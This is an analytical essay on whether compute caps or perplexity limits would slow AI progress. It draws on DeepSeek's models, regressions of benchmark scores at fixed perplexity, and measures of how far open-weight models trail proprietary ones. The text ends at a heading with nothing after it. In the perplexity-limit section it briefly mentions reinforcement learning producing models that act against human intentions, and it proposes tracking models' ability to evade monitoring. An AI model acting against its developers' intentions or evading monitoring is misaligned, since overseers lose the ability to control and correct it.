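Companies could settle whether efficiency gains depend on scale by publishing comparisons in which they run each year's new methods at the previous year's scale and work out how much compute the older methods would have needed to match them. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Tillman and Davidson, argues for releasing such data. The figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed can't answer the question, because OpenAI released only one loss for each of 13 models, which doesn't show how the same methods would have performed with less compute.

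### Limiting training runs or limiting research

Tillman draws two policy conclusions. The first is that a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than people thought, which weakens the case for also restricting research, including under a treaty with a fixed limit. This follows only if the useful improvements still to come need training runs larger than the limit allows. Improvements that already help smaller runs would still make the limit less effective, as would better data.

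The second conclusion concerns plans that try to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. One of them, *AI 2040*, would allow training runs to grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Tillman expects the attempt to slow progress to fail because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, and researchers could hardly overlook it.

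The same effect makes new methods harder to discover under a cap. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could do worse than the old ones in small runs but better in large ones. Capped developers might discard such methods after testing them, or never learn that they work. This would slow progress beyond the paused frontier more than progress towards it, because followers can copy methods that the leaders have shown to work at scale. They can do so only if the leaders have published the methods and the methods still help in the largest runs the cap allows.

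## DeepSeek-V3, a strong model trained with limited chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose access to advanced chips was limited by US export controls, is the best-known example of a developer making up for scarce compute with better methods. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

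### A shortage of chips without a ceiling on training runs

Export controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy and how many. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The main difference, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is that Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

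But no rule limited how many operations DeepSeek could use to train one model. The final run used its chips for less than two months. In a year at the same speed, those chips would have performed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. Export controls only made a run of that size slow, while a compute cap would have prohibited it.

The controls also don't fully block access to restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) analyses the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models these companies released from April 2026 onwards contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts from export to China. The patterns show which hardware generated a model's starting parameters, which makes it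 likely, but doesn't prove, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips.

### A tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

The usual comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that came out five months before V3 and performed no better.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion of 671 billion | all 405 billion |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
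| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time | 2.788 million H800 hours | 30.84 million H100 hours |

Zhao and colleagues give the operations per token, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama's chip time. The amount of text used to train Llama 3 comes from *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that used a smaller model from the same family. Multiplying operations per token by the number of tokens gives the training compute.

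V3 took 11 times fewer GPU-hours and 10 times fewer operations than Meta's model, so DeepSeek got only about 12% more operations out of each GPU-hour than Meta did. The two companies used similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the reduction in GPU-hours came from using fewer operations per token, which helps developers under a cap on operations.

The tenfold saving in five months overstates the rate of progress, because Llama 3.1 405B is one of the models that Rohin Shah considered inefficient for their ability. GPT-4 is a better starting point. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, was trained with 5.7 times less compute, and scored 88.5% on MMLU to GPT-4's 86.4%. This implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.6 a year, which probably understates progress because V3 was the better model.

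The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total leaves out all earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, which would include any failed runs before the final one. During the final run, DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

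In one experiment excluded from V3's total, DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic by training a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. Assuming V2's 155 billion operations per token, the two models together took about 8% as much compute as V3. The total apparently also excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 series of models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

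### How DeepSeek saved compute, memory and time

V3's compressed attention saves memory. In a transformer, every layer computes keys and values for each token. The model uses the keys to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the values hold the information those tokens take from it. The model stores both while generating text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads, which run this mechanism in parallel, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. Without compression, storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

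V3 instead multiplies its internal representation of each token by a learned matrix, which shrinks it to 512 numbers. It stores these with 64 more that encode the token's position, and uses two other matrices to reconstruct the keys and values when needed. V3 therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768. At two bytes per number, this takes 70 kilobytes per token across its 61 layers. Llama 3.1 405B takes 516 kilobytes, even though its heads already share some keys and values. The saving matters mainly when the model is running, and does little to reduce the operations in training.

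The large saving in operations comes from activating only some of the experts for each token. Every layer after V3's first three contains 257 experts, one of which, the shared expert, processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output. Each token therefore uses only 5.5% of the model's parameters.

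A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly if the expert received too many tokens and rises slightly if it received too few. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

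DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between them. This communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and transferred data for one piece of work while computing another, which avoided nearly all of the delay.

Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of the 16-bit numbers that DeepSeek used as its baseline, and in theory they double the speed of the main calculations. But eight bits cover only a narrow range of values. Developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single outlier can then shrink the small values to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group or block.

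The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In tests, the loss differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25%.

Like faster code, 8-bit arithmetic doesn't help under a cap on operations. Its benefit is also hard to see in the comparison with Meta, where DeepSeek got only 12% more operations per GPU-hour. Doubling the speed should have produced a far larger gain, so communication and the higher-precision parts probably offset much of the speedup.

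### Which improvements need a large training run

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, used V3 as a case study of whether AI can keep improving when compute is scarce. They sort innovations into two types. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent innovations give large gains only at high compute and may hurt performance at low compute.

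They use published results to estimate compute-equivalent gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and classify both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order, gave about 1.7× each and are classified as compute-independent. The 11× for mixture-of-experts is the ratio of GPU-hours between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, such as their data.

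The team also ran experiments on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The larger one had 0.3% as many parameters as V3 uses for each token. The team trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured how quickly it reached the loss of an unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
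|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (faster attention code) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The two compute-dependent methods in the table are multi-query attention and sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. Both did better in the larger model, as the team predicted, but neither produced a net gain. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so the 3.5× gain in the paper's abstract may not hold for larger models.

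Some of the results also contradict each other. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the team's definition, its gain should be above 1, but it is reported as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency. The runs also lasted less than a tenth of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training of GPT-2 takes, so they mostly measure how fast a model learns early on.

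Henry Josephson, one of the team, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that DeepSeek's most valuable methods were compute-dependent, meaning that they work best at scale. The team didn't test this in its experiments, because it had too little compute to train mixture-of-experts models and did not try compressed attention or 8-bit arithmetic, so the claim rests on earlier publications and on V3 itself. It is still plausible for mixture-of-experts, whose advantage also grew with compute in the later estimates that James Tillman cites.

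If Josephson is right, a developer under a low cap would gain less than DeepSeek did from the same methods. These methods worked in V3's training run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so followers with a cap of that size or more can rely on them. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls slow progress without stopping it. V3 supports this, although it provides little evidence about very small budgets.

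### Compute as the constraint in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek has continued to describe compute as a limit on its models. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company said its model had narrower world knowledge than leading proprietary models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", and that it planned to fix this with more pretraining compute. It reported results comparable to GPT-5's on reasoning benchmarks, though.

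DeepSeek carried out that plan with V4, which it previewed in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of both versions and the amount of training text, so we can estimate pretraining compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens. This simpler formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3.

| Model | Active parameters | Training text | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
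| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek did not make its progress since 2024 on a fixed compute budget. But V4-Pro used only about a quarter of the compute that Llama 3.1 405B had used two years earlier, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

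V4-Flash is better evidence about progress under a compute cap. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, even though its pretraining used about a quarter less compute than the original V3's. DeepSeek therefore kept improving its models for 16 months at roughly constant compute, though it trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3. V4-Flash still did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks.

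The shortage also affects how many people can use the models. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek charged up to 12 times more for V4-Pro than for V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected these constraints to ease once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of 2026. In November, users in China still reported new limits on free accounts, according to Lim's (2026) *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*.

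Training models on Chinese chips is harder than running finished models on them. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, but *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Liang told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

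Chinese developers have also made up for scarce chips by training on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this.

Both routes narrowed in November 2026. On 16 November the US announced rules to stop overseas data centres with advanced chips from serving companies based in China, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links the two measures to delays in releases such as GLM-5.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The measures came so close together that nobody can yet say how much of the delay is due to restricted compute.

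Moonshot expects that losing all access to overseas computing would alone lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A cap on each training run would not cause that kind of delay, because it doesn't limit the number of runs.

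## What better data and post-training add to an unchanged base model

DeepSeek improved its models at roughly constant compute by changing their design, training text and post-training together, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) estimates how much models gain when the results of pretraining stay the same. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models by how well their base models, the versions after pretraining and before post-training, predict text. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress needed no improvement in text prediction.

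### The proposal to limit perplexity

Ivanov was responding to Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on perplexity, which Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Apart from the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of post-training, Pachocki conceded two weaknesses that Larsen and colleagues list: a given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

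Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections. The first was that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the other two. The second was that developers could easily make their loss figures worse without weakening their models. The third was that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

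Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They still favour a perplexity limit because companies could tighten the rules later and auditors would probably notice such blatant gaming. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

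A developer under a compute cap has no reason to make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. In this case, perplexity is useful because statisticians can use it to hold pretraining constant and measure what everything else adds.

### Nineteen models and one regression

Ivanov started with every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, then dropped DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it didn't fit on the machine. The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

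Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. Models also divide text into tokens of different lengths, and a long token is harder to guess than a short one, so Ivanov adjusted the figures to remove this effect. The next step was to fit a straight-line formula:

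ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient b is the gain from a base model that predicts text better. This section concerns c, the yearly gain among models whose base versions predict text equally well. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

| Trend | ECI points a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight reasoning models at fixed perplexity | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
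| Open-weight frontier since reasoning models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
| Overall frontier | 16.6 | |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%. Epoch AI's trend, as Ivanov quotes it, puts overall frontier progress at 16.6 points a year. If a follower is one year of that progress behind a paused frontier and gains 6.9 points a year, it needs 2.4 years to catch up, or between 1.8 and 3.5 years across the interval. Another Epoch AI analysis puts frontier progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the follower would close a gap of that size in two years.

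The choice of text made little difference. This partly answers a criticism from the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that OpenAI measures perplexity on code and that recent models train more heavily on code. Stricter checks, such as using only one company's models, could change the result more, but the 52% estimate was within every variant's margin of error.

The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months apart from perplexity. That includes better reinforcement learning, more compute for it, training on stronger models' outputs, and text that improves reasoning without improving general prediction. The regression can't separate their effects. It also assumes that a year of such improvements adds as many points to a weak base model as to a strong one.

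Another possible error would make 6.9 too high. Perplexity measures a base model's quality imperfectly, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of an imperfectly measured cause. If later models had better base versions in ways that perplexity didn't capture, the formula would attribute that part of the gain to the date.

### OpenAI's three years of nearly constant perplexity

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) provides a second test by comparing OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The comparison has flaws, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens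 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the test used only a small amount of text.

Gains at fixed perplexity were much faster for part of this period than in Ivanov's sample. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI went from 127 points with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 in April 2025, at almost the same loss. That is 22 points in eleven months, or more than three times Ivanov's rate. (The two indices are close for these models. Epoch AI gives o3 147 points.)

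Most of the difference probably comes from the switch to reasoning models, which happened between those two releases and before Ivanov's sample begins. A follower that already trains reasoning models can't repeat that switch, so 6.9 points a year is the more realistic figure for it.

### Fixed perplexity is stricter than fixed compute

Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the results carry over to the leading companies' models, which is far from certain. A compute cap would slow a developer less, because better text and model designs lower perplexity without extra compute.

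By Ivanov's figures, better base models contributed roughly 6.4 of the 13.3 points the open-weight frontier gained each year. A compute cap would rule out the part of this that came from larger training runs, but not the part that came from better pretraining methods. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, so the table shows three possible splits.

| Share of base-model gains that needs no extra compute | Points a year under a cap | Time to gain 16.6 points |
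|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 2.4 years |
| Half | 10.1 | 1.6 years |
| All | 13.3 | 1.2 years |

The first row understates progress in pretraining, since DeepSeek improved its base models between V3 and V4-Flash without using more pretraining compute. But all three rows are based on gains at fixed perplexity continuing at 6.9 points a year, which may not happen if a cap also limits the compute for reinforcement learning.

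The two kinds of limit also differ in what happens to new pretraining methods. Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering methods they weren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could leak or steal these methods, and that a company that broke the limit could recover most of the forgone progress very quickly.

OpenAI may recently have shown how quickly a developer can put accumulated research and compute to use. Cotra and Denain date the sharp acceleration in its pretraining to February 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute within five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

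If the companies that had paused kept doing research, they could build up a backlog of unused improvements, while developers under a compute cap could use each improvement as they found it.

### How much of the progress is better data

Better training text is an obvious way to improve a model under a cap on operations, because operations used on spam or repeated boilerplate can't be used on something useful. Developers filter out such material and adjust the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose in the training mix. They also add synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, such as explanations and worked solutions.

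The best direct measurement is the experiment by Patel and Han. Over six years, they measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models, or about 1.5× and 1.2× a year. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the total. The newer text collections drew on more of the web, with better extraction and filtering.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho also argues that most software progress comes from data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. Ho relies partly on Beren Millidge, who points to the change from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, closely matched to the tasks developers care about. Microsoft's Phi models are one example of how much synthetic text can improve a small model. Millidge also cites the effort companies put into data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion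 by August 2025, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

The spending shows that companies find data valuable, but not how much training compute it saves. On the other side, some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude models that learned from synthetic data or from stronger models. Ho isn't convinced that the numbers add up. Patel and Han's experiment is more precise, but it used small training runs and easy tests, and covered only pretraining. It is good evidence that data matters more than model design at that scale, but weaker evidence about the largest models.

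The distinction matters to a capped developer mainly because data and methods spread differently. Anyone can download a public text collection and benefit from it at once. Privately commissioned data is harder to copy than an idea in a paper, though a follower with enough money can buy its own.

### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning replace pretraining

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model tries a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and a program checks each answer or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to imitate. After many rounds, models learn to work through a problem at length, notice mistakes and try a different approach.

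A developer can therefore replace some pretraining with reinforcement learning, and some training with inference, the computation needed to run the finished model.

In the same Epoch AI analysis, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A study by Ho and Arden Berg, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

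It is hard to say how much of this came from training and how much from inference because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found none on the one that uses WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. One possible reason is that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. If so, a capped developer could catch up quickly on the abilities it trains for and much more slowly on others.

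### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of post-training replacing pretraining compute. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 with what *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called built-in thinking, which means it answers easy questions quickly and reasons longer about hard ones. Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT had taken about 100 times more than the last. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 on the ECI equalled an average year of progress at the frontier.

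Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took less than 0.2% of its GPU-hours. With so little going into the second stage, developers could multiply it several times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance, and illustrates this with round numbers:

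| Two ways to reach GPT-4.5's performance | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These figures are not OpenAI's actual costs, and they all leave out the experiments that came before the final run. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The $22 million is not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost, because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

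OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the experimental compute and the post-training data, while rivals such as Anthropic were beating it at coding. Reinforcement learning is also slower and more expensive on a large model, because the model has to generate every attempt. Developers therefore tend to try new reasoning methods on smaller models first. This should suit a follower with a low compute cap, if its model is strong enough to learn from those methods.

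A tenfold saving in compute closes a tenfold gap at once, but only if the frontier model doesn't use the same methods. A follower with good reasoning methods could match GPT-4.5, which lacks them, with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. GPT-5 and later models already use such methods, so they would only keep the follower from falling further behind, and it would need new ones to catch up.

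### How long post-training can keep improving under a cap

A cap on total training compute would also cover reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer puts 1% of a fixed total into post-training. It can multiply that share by ten and still keep about 91% of its original pretraining compute. Multiplying it by fifty takes half of the total and leaves about half of the original pretraining compute. After that, post-training compute can at most double, which would leave none for pretraining.

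Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer would go from using 1% of its training compute on post-training to using half in less than seven months. In September 2025, Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year, because tripling post-training compute would soon take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole training budget.

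Part of Ivanov's 6.9 points a year must come from this growth in post-training compute, but nobody knows how much because developers don't publish enough about it to establish a trend. If much of the gain came from using more compute, progress at fixed perplexity would slow once a capped developer had shifted its compute towards reinforcement learning. Better methods and better practice tasks would still help after that.

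So far the faster progress has lasted. A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's best ECI scores over time. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores rose at a roughly steady rate before the change and at a faster steady rate afterwards. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the method did more than raise scores once. But neither company's compute was capped, so their records can't show what happens when total compute stops growing.

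Epoch AI's figures on the best models are more encouraging for a capped developer. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The leading companies therefore made rapid progress under something close to a fixed limit on the compute for each training run, though not on their research.

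The supply of good practice tasks could become the tighter constraint. Each environment needs a task, the tools to attempt it and a reliable way to grade the result. Epoch AI lists how fast developers can build environments as one of the limits on reinforcement learning. A compute cap doesn't make environments harder to build, and it gives developers more reason to put money and staff into them. Kaplan's worry about a shift to reinforcement learning applies here too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies held back in pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train.

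A cap on training runs doesn't limit inference, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips must divide them among serving users, running experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Even without a legal limit, progress that relied on ever longer reasoning would eventually become too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains didn't come from this kind of scaling. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. A longer task also costs more when a person does it, so rising costs are a problem only if they outpace task length.

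It is unclear whether post-training will eventually need better base models. Ivanov thinks the measured trend might not hold if developers could improve only post-training and inference. Larsen and colleagues are also unsure, but think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build more capable successors despite a limit on perplexity. A compute cap would not stop a developer from producing that AI researcher if it already had a good enough base model and enough compute left under the cap to post-train it.

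## How far open-weight models trail and what a US halt would change

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best proprietary one. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. If the leading US companies stopped improving their models, rivals would probably need more than three months to catch up, because much of their speed comes from following leaders that are still improving.

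### How to compute a lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Raschka chose this index because the tests behind the better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate, the same type of statistical model as the ECI.

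The lag grows by a day every day until another open-weight model sets a record, which is why it rose between November and December even though Kimi had not gotten worse. It is therefore smallest just after a record-setting release. On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Part of the lag can come from a delay in publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to release the weights on 27 July, which would account for 11 of the 95 days.

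This kind of lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier. The proprietary frontier first reached Ergo's score of 323 on 9 June and Kimi's 337 on 1 September, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 368. The frontier took 84 days to gain the 14 points that separate the two open-weight models. At that pace, Kimi would need six months to gain the 31 points that separate it from the top, twice the reported lag.

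The same thing happened in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 was also nine points below Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, and nobody could know then how long it would take to close that gap.

### Why the answer depends on the test

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend in one index until open-weight models' lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index. Dborin had also repeated the analysis on all 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On the coding index the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two,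 while on most of the other measures it had grown slightly.

Public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML test, covers 17 benchmarks. For every five-point step on a benchmark, the team measured the time between the first proprietary model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data.

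The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found a long lag when it included two tests that developers could not have trained on. It put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind, compared with DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months.

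The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months on the ECI from January to late May 2026. It recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months. Six months seems the better estimate, because the average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's 14 points a year.

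Differences between skills can be larger than any of the differences above. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test when it came out, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it trailed the best models in the cyber tests published a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

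Open-weight models seem to be catching up on cyber tasks. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. It also reported a lag of about seven months on a non-cyber test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

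### Why a moving frontier is easier to follow

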